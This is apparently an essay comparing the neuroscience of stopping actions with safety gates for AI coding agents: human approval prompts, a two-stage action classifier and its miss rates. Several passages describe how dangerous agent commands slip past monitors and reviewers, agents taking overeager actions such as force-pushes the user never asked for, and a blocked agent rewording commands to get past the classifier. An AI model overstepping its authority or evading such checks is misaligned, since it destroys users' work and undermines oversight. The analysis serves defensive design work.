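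The right inferior frontal gyrus responded to the up arrow in all three blocks. It responded about as strongly when participants had to press for the arrow as when they had to withhold a press, although withholding was much harder (about 14 errors on average, compared with fewer than one for pressing). Hampshire and colleagues conclude that the area detects signals relevant to the current task, whether or not those signals require stopping.

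The area could still send a stop command if it contains some cells that notice signals and others that inhibit movement, which a scanner cannot tell apart. Hampshire and colleagues answer that both groups would then have been active in the stopping block, so it should have produced the largest response. This is a fair answer, but with only 14 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

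Rarity alone doesn't seem enough to produce the frontal response. In *The Role of Stimulus Salience and Attentional Capture Across the Neural Hierarchy*, many frontal areas responded strongly to rare stop signals only in blocks where people had to act on them.

Newer experiments add a signal that people should ignore. Weber and colleagues compare this to a hiker who has to tell a snake on the path from a fallen branch. In *Cortical Contributions to Attentional Orienting and Response Cancellation in Action Stopping* (Kemp, Salomoni and colleagues, 2026), people had to press two buttons at once when two green arrows appeared. If an arrow turned orange, they had to stop that hand, and if it turned purple, they still had to press both buttons. The researchers estimated brain activity in 28 people by shining near-infrared light through the skull.

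The pre-SMA was more active on successful stops than on ignore trials. The inferior frontal gyrus showed no significant difference, which fits the attention account. The purple arrow did catch people's attention, because it slowed their presses from 498 to 582 ms on average. But ignore signals were about half as common as stop signals, so they may have been more surprising, which could have hidden a real difference. Schaum, Pinzuti and colleagues (2021) argue against the attention account in *Right inferior frontal gyrus implements motor inhibitory control via beta-band oscillations*.

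The STN's part in the account is also in doubt. Pooled scans from five stop-signal experiments, covering 174 people and including Aron and Poldrack's own data, show more activity in the inferior frontal gyrus on successful stops than on ordinary presses, but no such increase in the STN. The STN was more active when stopping failed, perhaps in reaction to the mistake. This doesn't rule out a stop command, because the human STN is so small that an ordinary scan covers it with three or four measuring points, and electrode recordings from patients link it to successful stopping.

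The evidence that the right inferior frontal gyrus helps people notice important signals is now better than the evidence that it specialises in inhibition. The pre-SMA may be more closely tied to the act of stopping, though Kemp and colleagues' method is too slow to show which area acts first.

### Stops that never start

If p is the share of stop signals that end in a trigger failure, with no stop process at all, then

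chance of pressing despite the signal = p + (1 − p) × race value

where the race value is the chance that the go process wins once the stop process has started. In the earlier example with a delay of 200 ms, the race value was 21%. If 5% of signals fail to trigger a stop, the chance of pressing is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.21, or about 25%. Faster stopping can lower the race value, but it can't bring the total below p. The monitor that missed 10% of dangerous commands in the previous section follows the same formula.

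Trigger failures also distort SSRT, because the standard method treats every press on a stop trial as a race the stop process lost. Suppose a person's true stopping time is 220 ms, 16% of stop signals fail to trigger the stop process, and the computer adjusts the delay until the person presses on half of the stop trials. With the same go times as before, the standard method gives 244 ms, making the person seem slower at stopping than they are because on some trials the stop process never began.

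Trigger failures matter for interpreting the evidence from brain damage. In *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation*, Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022) tested 16 people with damage to that area, 16 with damage elsewhere and 32 healthy people, and used a statistical model that estimates trigger failures separately. The trigger failure rate was 16% in the first group, 3% in their healthy counterparts and 2% in people with damage elsewhere. By the standard method, the first group's SSRT was 76 ms longer than that of their healthy counterparts. When the model accounted for trigger failures, the gap was about 35 ms, and the data were nearly compatible with no gap.

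The patients' brain waves were consistent with this. Stop signals didn't produce the usual increase in brief bursts of frontal beta waves, but when a burst did occur, the usual change over the movement areas followed. Choo and colleagues conclude that the patients can carry out a stop but have trouble starting one. *Failures of cognitive control or attention?* similarly attributes poor stopping in schizophrenia to how patients process the signal, rather than to inhibition itself.

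Still, Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke (2025) point out in *Reliability of triggering the stop process* that a trigger failure can occur either because a person misses the signal or because they notice it but fail to turn it into a command to stop. Choo's patients could have had either problem. The dispute about the inferior frontal gyrus may have lasted so long because noticing a stop signal and ordering a stop are neighbouring steps that are hard to distinguish.

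Healthy people have trigger failures too. Sebastian and colleagues studied 113 adults and estimated an average rate of 10.5%, with a range of 2.5% to 45%. Each person had only 32 stop trials, so the individual estimates are rough. People with more trigger failures tended to have less activity in the STN when they stopped successfully, and less in the substantia nigra when they failed to stop. Sebastian and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable triggering depends on the hyperdirect pathway, the fast route from the cortex to the STN.

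The STN result is more informative. A high rate of trigger failures would lower average activity on failed stops in any case, because no stop process ran on many of those trials. Successful stops nearly always involve a stop process, so the weaker STN activity on those trials needs another explanation. However, the correlations were only about −0.3, and the link with the inferior frontal gyrus was weaker still. Most of these scans are also in the pooled data, which showed no average increase in STN activity on successful stops. The two findings are compatible, because STN activity can vary between people even when the average doesn't rise.

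Trigger failures also make it harder to interpret the finding by Doekemeijer and colleagues that SSRT is 11 or 12 ms shorter when stop signals are common. Most earlier experiments also found a shorter SSRT, but they were usually small and the difference was rarely significant. The stop process may speed up when stop signals are common, or there may be fewer trigger failures. In the example above, cutting trigger failures from 8% to zero would shorten the estimated SSRT by about 11 ms even if the stop process didn't change. Doekemeijer and colleagues tried to measure trigger failures separately, but the model didn't fit their data, so we don't yet know whether the stop process speeds up.

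### One dangerous command among many prompts

A user deciding whether to approve a command doesn't have to race to stop it, because it won't run unless they approve it. They can still fail to notice the danger, or notice something odd and misjudge it.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large trial of how often people overseeing a coding agent approve dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment and approved its commands as they went. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what.

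The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's action classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers rejected only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

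Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test. The testers were also not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A developer with a real database might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than they otherwise would.

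The trial supports the claim that people miss most dangerous commands in this setting. But it measured only false negatives, so it can't show by itself that the classifier is the better gate overall.

Some evidence from real use supports this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, a model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The comparison is observational, and people who choose manual approval may give their agents different work.

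Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, but only 3% of its permission prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous, and most permission prompts should be approved. Still, it shows that the same users will read and disagree when the question is about what they want.

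### How much rarity explains

The obvious explanation for the trial is that people stop looking for things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, cutting the share of displays that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. The effect worries people who run cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where targets are present in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

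Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets more often. People may become more inclined to answer "nothing there", may never look directly at the target, or may look at it and dismiss it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that searchers' minds wander. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Accuracy was lower when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

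The measure relies on self-reports, and the analyses didn't all agree. But the explanation links the two bodies of research, because Sebastian and colleagues also connect trigger failures with mind wandering. It also fits the approval prompt, since a tester who is thinking about a bug when the prompt appears is thinking about something other than the prompt, even though they aren't daydreaming.

Rarity can't fully explain the missed commands. Wolfe's searchers found 70% of targets that appeared on one display in a hundred, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of dangerous commands that appeared once in a session of perhaps dozens of prompts. The searchers knew what their target looked like and had no other task, whereas the testers were also writing code and had no warning that a dangerous command was coming. Laboratory stop signals are also distinctive, but a dangerous command appears in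 the same box, with the same buttons, as the harmless ones before it.

"Approval fatigue", the usual name for careless approval after many prompts, explains even less of the result. If fatigue caused the entire fall from 17% to 5%, it still wouldn't explain why testers let 83% of dangerous commands through early in a session, when they were fresh. They may have brought the habit of clicking "Allow" from their ordinary work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people may also approve repeatedly because they need to keep their work moving.

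Even an attentive user can miss a dangerous action if the approval prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counts user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, so no prompt appeared. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Poor information probably explains less of what happened in Anthropic's trial, where the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

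Developers may also pay less attention to approval prompts because they rely on another check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval prompts less closely. Relying on interruption is risky for fast, destructive commands, which may finish before the developer can stop them.

The research on rare signals therefore predicts the direction of Anthropic's result, and mind wandering is a plausible part of the cause. But that research doesn't predict nearly this many misses. The additional misses probably come from asking people to make a safety decision in the middle of other work without telling them what to look for.

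### Fewer prompts and better ones

If attention is limited, a harness that prompts the user for approval more often can be less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two gates for the same coding agent, one that prompts the user five times and another that does so hundreds of times. With the second gate, by the three-hundredth harmless request, the user is ready to approve anything, including a malicious one. Microsoft has argued for sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions to review, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

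Showing users fewer prompts would help, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it wouldn't be enough. Even the testers who had seen few prompts missed five out of six dangerous commands. A larger share of the remaining prompts must also be for dangerous actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls and one is dangerous. A user who reviews them all has to find one call in 200. If a classifier shows the user only five, including the dangerous one, the user has to find one in five, and the search experiments suggest that people are much better at finding targets that are this common.

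The classifier will miss some dangerous calls, and then no prompt appears. The formula for trigger failures covers this as well. If p is the share of dangerous calls that the classifier misses and h is the share that the user approves after a warning, then

chance that a dangerous call runs = p + (1 − p) × h

With p at 11%, as in the trial, and h at 30%, the chance is 38%, compared with 11% if the classifier blocked everything it flagged. Letting a user overrule the classifier therefore reduces safety, and is justified only where the user knows something the classifier doesn't, such as which branches they meant.

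That is a reason to ask about the user's intentions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, which fits users' readiness to reject plans. In the deleted-branches case, the user could easily have answered "Do you mean the branches on your machine or the ones on the team's server?" A later prompt could describe the command's effect instead of showing its text: "This will permanently delete 14 branches that belong to six people." *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone.

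Another idea is to make dangerous prompts less rare by adding harmless fakes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried this in visual search by mixing in extra displays with known targets and telling people afterwards whether they were right. People missed fewer targets, but when they were searching for two kinds, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the fakes contained it. Eye tracking showed that people had learned to look for the features of the common fakes rather than inspect more of each display.

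A harness that tested its users with fake deletions might therefore make them better at spotting deletions but no better at spotting an email that leaks a login key. Attackers could take advantage of that. Nobody tries to hide the signal in the stop-signal task, whereas the Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

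Fakes would be more useful for measurement. A company could insert a few of each kind among its developers' real prompts, make sure approving one does nothing, and count how many people approve them. This would give an estimate of h for people working on their own code, which Anthropic's trial couldn't provide. The company could also ask those who approved a fake what they thought the command would do. People who can't say probably never read it, and people who describe it correctly need something other than a clearer prompt.

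## A fast broad pause followed by a slower decision

Noticing a signal is hard to separate from stopping for it, perhaps because the brain doesn't fully separate the two. According to the pause-then-cancel model, any surprising or important signal sets off a quick pause that briefly holds back all movement, whether or not it means "stop". A slower process then either cancels the action or lets it go ahead. A pedestrian who hears a horn might freeze with one foot off the kerb, then carry on after seeing that the car is in another street.

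Auto mode, in which Anthropic's coding agent relies on an action classifier instead of asking the user, has a similar design. A quick check flags too many tool calls, and a slower check then allows most of the flagged calls. Neuroscientists dispute whether the brain stops in two stages, so it matters how much the case for the software depends on the answer.

### Recordings from rats

*A Pause-then-Cancel model of stopping* (Schmidt and Berke, 2017) proposed the model to explain recordings from the basal ganglia of rats. Each rat held its nose in a hole until a high or low tone signalled a move to the left or the right. On 30% of trials a burst of noise followed the tone, and the rat had to stay put to earn a sugar pellet. Several groups of cells responded to the noise, one after another.

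| Cells | Time after the stop signal | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| STN | About 15 ms | Fire more, whether or not the stop succeeds |
| Substantia nigra, an output nucleus | About 35 ms | Fire more, but only when the stop succeeds |
| Pallidum | 60 to 80 ms | Fire more after the stop signal but not after the go signal |
| Striatum | About 150 ms | Movement-related firing drops when the stop succeeds |

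The STN responded first, but its response would make a poor stop command. The same cells responded to the go signal, and many fired only once. In Schmidt and Berke's simulations, a signal that brief could not have held off the inhibition that the striatum sends to the output cells just before a movement.

They therefore divide stopping into two steps, a pause and a cancel process. In the pause, the STN excites the output cells, which briefly strengthens the brake on movement, provided the striatum hasn't already begun to silence those cells. This gives a special group of pallidal cells time to cancel the movement. They send fibres back to the striatum and inhibit the cells that were driving it.

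An animal benefits from having both a fast pause and a slower decision. A fast mechanism alone would have to interrupt behaviour at every sudden noise, and a careful one alone would often finish too late. With both, a false alarm delays the animal only for the length of the pause, which Schmidt and Berke put at tens of milliseconds, compared with hundreds for preparing an ordinary movement.

The STN may respond this fast only in these rats, which had trained for months with a stop signal that always came at the same delay within a session. A response at 15 ms also leaves the frontal cortex no time to contribute, since even the area of cortex that first receives sound takes about 12 ms to respond. *A selective role for ventromedial subthalamic nucleus in inhibitory control* (Pasquereau and Turner, 2017) found STN cells in monkeys that fired more after a signal to abandon a movement, but typically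 only about 32 ms before the stop was complete.

### The human version

In *The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping*, Diesburg and Wessel (2021) mapped the model onto the human brain, proposing that the right inferior frontal cortex starts the pause through the hyperdirect pathway and the pre-SMA cancels the action through the indirect pathway.

This proposal would settle the argument about whether the right inferior frontal cortex detects signals or inhibits movement, because detecting any important signal would itself inhibit movement. The area should then respond even to signals that people only count, as Hampshire and colleagues found. The proposal also fits Kemp and colleagues' finding that the pre-SMA, but not the inferior frontal gyrus, was more active when people stopped than when they ignored a signal.

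The early suppression seems to be broad. Researchers measure it by applying a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex and recording the muscle twitch it causes. Diesburg and Wessel cite studies in which stopping a hand movement shrank the twitch in the leg, and stopping speech shrank it in the hand.

Their version is awkward to test, though, because experimenters usually isolate stopping by comparing it with a condition in which people notice a similar signal but don't stop. If every noticeable signal causes some inhibition, that comparison subtracts part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

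### Stop both hands, stop one, or ignore

In *A cortico-subthalamic circuit rapidly engages and releases inhibition of specific movements*, Soh, Hervault and colleagues (2026) recorded directly from the STN. Their fifteen participants had Parkinson's disease and implanted stimulators that could also transmit recordings wirelessly, so they could attempt a fairly complicated task long after surgery, most of them on their usual medication.

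On most trials, two white circles appeared and the patients pressed a button with each index finger. Sometimes the circles then changed colour. If both turned gold, the patients had to stop both hands. If only one turned gold, they had to stop that hand and still press with the other. If both turned blue, they had to press as usual. Each kind of signal came on 10% of trials.

| Trial | Average response time |
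|---|---|
| Press with both hands, no signal | 673 ms |
| Press with one hand, no signal | 711 ms |
| Ignore the signal and press with both hands | 809 ms |
| Stop one hand and press with the other | 955 ms |

The blue circles slowed the patients by 136 ms, although the patients didn't have to change what they did. That is more than the tens of milliseconds that Schmidt and Berke suggested. A similar signal slowed Kemp and colleagues' participants by 84 ms, so Parkinson's disease may account for part of the difference.

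The recordings suggest what happened during the delay. The STN produces brief bursts of beta waves, which become rarer as a person prepares to move. All three signals quickly brought the bursts back to their resting rate, and muscle activity dipped at about the same time. After the signal to stop both hands, the burst rate then rose above the resting rate and stayed there for more than a second. After the other two signals, the bursts became rare again, muscle activity returned, and the patients pressed.

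This is the sequence that the pause-then-cancel model predicts, but one detail is awkward for it. Soh and colleagues trained a program to tell the trials apart using recordings from the scalp, and it could not distinguish the three signals from one another until about 450 ms after they appeared. The SSRT averaged 330 ms. On these figures, the patients had stopped before their brain activity showed any detectable difference between "stop" and "ignore", so it looks as though the pause did the stopping. (With 15 patients, an earlier difference could have been too small to detect.)

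Soh and colleagues speculate that winning the race once isn't enough, and that the stop process may have to "keep winning" for some time to prevent a late press. They leave this for later studies to test. The burst rate also rose above its resting level after the patients had pressed on the other trials, so the long rise after a complete stop might instead mark the end of an action, however it ended, rather than a continuing effort to suppress one.

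The recordings also cannot show that two pathways are involved, because the hyperdirect and indirect pathways both run through the STN and an electrode there picks up their combined effect.

### Whether the pause is enough

Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the broad suppression is enough to stop the movement. They measured when partial muscle activity ended on successful stop trials. If it ended during the broad suppression and before the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), stopping the movement would not require a later cancel process.

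| | Finger press | Arm reach, stopped before it began |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle activity starts to fall | 155 ms | 138 ms |
| Muscle activity ends | 201 ms | 168 ms |
| SSRT | 217 ms | 264 ms |

A command takes about 23 ms to travel from the cortex to the finger, so the cortex probably stopped sending it about 177 ms after the stop signal. In the same people, the broad suppression lasted until at least 180 ms.

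The suppression also ended sooner when the arm had already started moving. In that case, the twitches in an unused hand muscle were back to normal by 200 ms, just as the muscle at the back of the shoulder began to brake the arm. When the arm never moved, the suppression lasted until at least 300 ms. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues take this as a sign that a single mechanism adjusts to the movement it has to stop.

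They also explain why other researchers thought muscle activity outlasts the SSRT. Those researchers lined up many trials on the stop signal and averaged them. Muscle activity ends at a different time on each trial, so the average fades slowly even if every burst ends abruptly. The same criticism applies to Soh and colleagues, who averaged trials the same way and report muscle activity well after the SSRT on trials where both hands had to stop.

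The case against a cancel process also has gaps. In the finger experiment, muscle activity ended before the SSRT on only 64% of successful stops. The true share is probably higher, because this figure compares each trial's muscle timing with one average SSRT per person. In the reaching experiment, the share was 88%. An inactive muscle also doesn't prove that the striatum has stopped driving the movement, and Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a contribution from the striatum or pallidum. Their results explain how the first burst of muscle activity ends, but it's still unclear whether something else then has to keep the movement from starting again.

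Tatz, Carlson and colleagues, who support the pause-then-cancel model, wrote in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping* (2024) that researchers had identified few, if any, signs of a separate cancel process in the motor system. In their experiment with magnetic pulses, one measure of inhibition increased equally for muscles that were used in the task and those that were not, while another increased more at later times. They conclude that several inhibitory processes influence stopping, which seems fair, but these processes need not form a pause followed by a cancellation.

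### Stopping and starting again

The tasks may be unable to settle the question. Researchers have used ignore signals to observe a pause without a cancellation, but Weber and colleagues point out that people in these experiments know they may have to stop. They may stop for any change of colour and start again once they see that it is blue, the ignore signal. The delay would then come from a deliberate stop and restart rather than an automatic pause.

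Some evidence supports this. When the same kind of signal appears in a task that never requires stopping, it interrupts muscle activity less often and delays the press less. Both effects are smaller but still present, so some of the pause may be automatic. Weber and colleagues want experiments that compare equally striking and equally rare signals inside and outside a stopping task.

Global stopping halts every movement under way, while selective stopping halts one and lets another continue. Studies that timed stopping from muscle activity or used newer statistical models found the two equally fast. An influential theory had held that global stopping uses the fast hyperdirect pathway and selective stopping the slower indirect one, partly because the SSRT was longer when people knew in advance which hand they might have to stop. But the SSRT formula assumes a single go process and a single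 stop process, and stopping one hand while the other continues involves more than that.

Weber and colleagues describe a simpler account, the "simultaneously inhibit and start" model, in which the signal to stop one hand stops both and at the same time starts a new press with the hand that should continue. On this view, preparing the new press took up much of the 955 ms in Soh and colleagues' experiment. Supporters of the pause-then-cancel model have changed its second stage from "cancel" to "retune", so that it can either abandon a movement or adjust it. The revised model fits more of the results, but its second stage is harder to distinguish from an ordinary decision to move.

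There is good evidence for the quick, broad suppression, but not for a distinct cancel process in humans. A builder who copied the two-stage design because the brain uses it would be relying on a second stage that is not well supported in humans.

### How auto mode checks a tool call

Anthropic described auto mode's design in March 2026. Fixed rules settle most tool calls before any classifier runs. Tools that can only read or search run immediately, and so do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. When a user turns auto mode on, the harness drops very broad allow rules, such as one that permits every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous calls bypass the classifier.

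Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier, which works in two stages. First, a filter that is instructed to err on the side of blocking answers only yes or no. If it flags a call, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. The two stages differ only in the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

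Anthropic tested the filter alone and then both stages together. The ordinary calls came from its employees' work. The overeager actions were real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and the data leaks were artificial.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | 850 blocked (8.5%) | 40 blocked (0.4%) |
| 52 overeager actions | 3 or 4 missed (6.6%) | About 9 missed (17%) |
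| 1,000 attempts to leak data | 18 missed (1.8%) | 57 missed (5.7%) |

The system blocks a call only if both stages object, so the reasoning stage can release calls but can't catch anything the filter missed. It released 810 of the 850 harmless calls, or 95%. It also released about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter had caught. The two rates for the whole system follow from these figures:

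false-positive rate = 0.085 × 0.047 = 0.4%

false-negative rate = 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.11 = 17%

The false alarms multiply and the misses add up. Any second stage that can only release calls makes this trade, however well it reasons.

Adding the second stage may still be a good trade. Suppose one call in a thousand is dangerous. Among 10,000 calls, the filter alone would block about 9 dangerous ones and 849 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be justified. It would interrupt the agent about once every twelve calls, and many users would turn it off. The two stages together would block about 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones, so about 17% of the blocks would be justified.

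The miss rate for overeager actions is a rough estimate because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The classifier missed a smaller share, 11%, in Anthropic's later trial with paid testers, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

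The product has changed since March. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* documentation as of December 2026, recent versions of the agent start in auto mode by default in the terminal and VS Code, on every plan. Rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips all checks. Auto mode also prompts the user before some deletions of critical folders, and no allow rule can approve these deletions. The error rates above are for the March version, which ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6, so they may not apply to the current version.

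### Seeing the danger and misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. Tidying a pull request can involve a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the new one.

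The classifier's instructions already treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than a request to act. Anthropic tried to reduce the errors by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

This may also explain why more dangerous calls get through when the reasoning stage is added. A filter instructed to block when in doubt gives little weight to reasons for allowing a call. A model that reasons about whether to release a call looks for evidence that the user wanted it, and in a long session it will often find something that resembles permission. Anthropic hasn't tested this explanation, but a builder could by removing the user's earlier approvals from the record and checking whether the reasoning stage then misses fewer dangerous calls.

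When the reasoning stage finds that an action is dangerous and the only evidence of consent is indirect, it should ask the user, because more reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from the record. Such cases should be rare enough that the questions don't become another stream of prompts to click through.

### What happens after a block

When a call is blocked, the session continues. The harness returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, and instructs it to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user. If no user is present, it ends the program.

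This makes the remaining false alarms tolerable. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, an agent that makes 200 calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If each one ended the session, long tasks would rarely finish. Instead, the agent usually just has to make one more attempt.

The limits work differently for honest mistakes and for an agent that persists. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen if false alarms were random, so a run of three is a good reason to call the user, although they aren't quite random because an agent often retries something similar. The limit of twenty is less informative in very long sessions, since 5,000 harmless calls would produce about twenty false alarms.

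Each time an agent retries a dangerous action, the classifier has another chance to miss it. If every attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that made three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure should be lower for an agent that repeats the same command, because it will probably get the same refusal. It could be higher for an agent that uses the reason for the refusal to reword its command. That reason helps a well-meaning agent find a safer route, but it could also help a badly behaved one get past the classifier. Builders should therefore measure misses per task as well as per call.

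### What a pause buys

In both auto mode and the pause-then-cancel model, the first check can be crude because a false alarm does little harm. A needless pause in the brain delays action by about a tenth of a second, and a needless flag in auto mode adds one round of reasoning.

The brain needs a quick pause to gain time for a decision, but a tool call held at a synchronous gate can wait safely for a slow classifier. The fast filter instead saves compute and the user's time. If a yes-or-no answer takes one unit of compute and reasoning takes twenty, reasoning about all 10,000 ordinary calls would take 200,000 units, while filtering them all and reasoning about 850 of them would take 27,000.

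The triggers differ too. In the model, a surprising signal sets off the pause, whether or not it means danger. Auto mode's filter checks every call that reaches it for danger, even if the call looks routine. A filter that reacted only to unusual calls would resemble the brain more closely but would be a worse check, because a destructive command can look much like the commands before it.

The case for auto mode doesn't depend on the neuroscience. If Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues are right that people stop in a single phase, the filter will still flag 850 calls and the reasoning stage will release 810 of them. Doctors do the same when they follow a cheap screening test with an accurate one. Anthropic could also run the filter alone and count its errors, but nobody has yet switched off the supposed cancel process in a person to see what the pause does by itself.

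The brain's reason for pausing does apply to an asynchronous monitor, because the command it watches is already running. An operating system can suspend a program and resume it later. A crude trigger, such as a match against a list of destructive operations, could suspend the program at once, and a slower classifier could then decide whether to kill it or let it continue. In the earlier example, a monitor that took 2 seconds to halt a command lost 39% of the races. If the trigger could suspend a command within 0.1 seconds, it would lose about 2.5%. For commands averaging half a second, it would lose 18% instead of 98%.

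False alarms would add little delay here as well. If the trigger wrongly suspended 8.5% of 200 calls for 2 seconds each, the total delay would be 34 seconds. But in the same example, a synchronous gate on only the 20 riskiest calls took about 30 seconds, and none of those calls could run before being checked. Suspension is therefore worth trying mainly where a gate can't detect the danger in advance, as when a long script determines which files to delete only halfway through its run.

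Software can also be more selective than the brain appears to be. If one of several helper agents sets off the trigger, the harness can suspend that helper and leave the rest running. If it can't identify the responsible helper, it could suspend them all and resume the harmless ones after a few seconds, much as the patients stopped both hands and then pressed with one. A builder would have to test this with real workloads, because a suspended program may keep a database locked while other programs wait, and suspending it doesn't recall a request that has already reached another server.

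## Several layers of control and how they fail

A coding agent may work under permission rules, an action classifier and a sandbox, with a person approving any remaining actions. Builders hope that each layer will catch what the others miss. The nervous system also has several levels of control between an intention and a muscle, but experiments that remove these levels show that most of them do something other than catch what the others miss.

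### Animals without a forebrain

The spinal cord sends the final commands to most of the body's muscles. The brainstem sits above it, followed by the basal ganglia and then the cortex. Physiologists learned what the lower levels can do alone by cutting their connections to the levels above.

Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, explain that the spinal cord can produce the rhythm of walking without instructions from the brain. A cat that loses its forebrain but keeps its brainstem can do more, depending on where the cut is made. *Brainstem control of locomotion and muscle tone* describes one cut that leaves the cat able only to stand by reflex, and another, slightly further forward and sparing part of the hypothalamus, after which it also walks spontaneously and keeps its balance. Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneous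 bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats*, put such cats on a treadmill with two belts and stimulated the spinal cord, which made them step forward with one hind leg and backward with the other.

Cats that lose only the cortex can look almost normal after a few weeks. Merel and colleagues quote David Rioch's early description of their recovery. In the first days, a cat that walked into a corner kept butting its head against the wall and escaped only by accident. Later it turned aside as soon as its whiskers touched an obstacle. Rats without most of the neocortex still feed, groom, swim and fight, though often at the wrong time or in the wrong place, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. *The regulation of rhythmic locomotion by motor cortical and dopaminergic inputs* reports that mice still step rhythmically with their forelegs after researchers silence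 the striatum and motor cortex.

Primates depend more on the cortex. At a medical congress in London in 1881, Friedrich Goltz exhibited a dog with large cortical lesions that could walk and avoid obstacles. David Ferrier exhibited a monkey that was paralysed on one side after he destroyed the motor cortex on the other. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *A robust role for motor cortex*, recount the debate and ask what the motor cortex does for an animal that can walk without it.

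In one experiment, 22 rats, half of them with damage to the motor cortex, learned to cross a row of raised steps in the dark for water. Both groups crossed equally fast while the steps were firm. When some of the steps first gave way without warning, most of the undamaged rats investigated the step or adjusted their stride at once. Only one of the 11 undamaged rats mainly responded by halting, compared with eight of the 11 damaged rats, some of which halted for several seconds. With practice, both groups learned to cross the unstable steps equally well. The motor cortex seems to have mattered when the steps first gave way and the rats needed a quick response that they had never practised.

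### What damage releases

In *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1884), the British neurologist John Hughlings Jackson argued that higher centres control the same movements as lower ones, in more complex combinations, and also suppress the lower centres. Damage to a higher centre should therefore take away an ability and also make the lower centres overactive, because they are no longer suppressed. Jackson's theory explains why a stroke in the motor cortex can leave a limb both weak and stiff.

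When a stroke destroys the subthalamic nucleus (STN) on one side of the brain, the opposite arm and leg may swing about violently. This looks more like the effect of a broken part than like Jackson's release, because the STN is part of the braking circuit and a healthy lower level doesn't produce flinging movements when left alone. Losing the STN should weaken the brake on movement, but the monkey evidence that Mink reviewed suggests that a weak brake isn't the whole cause.

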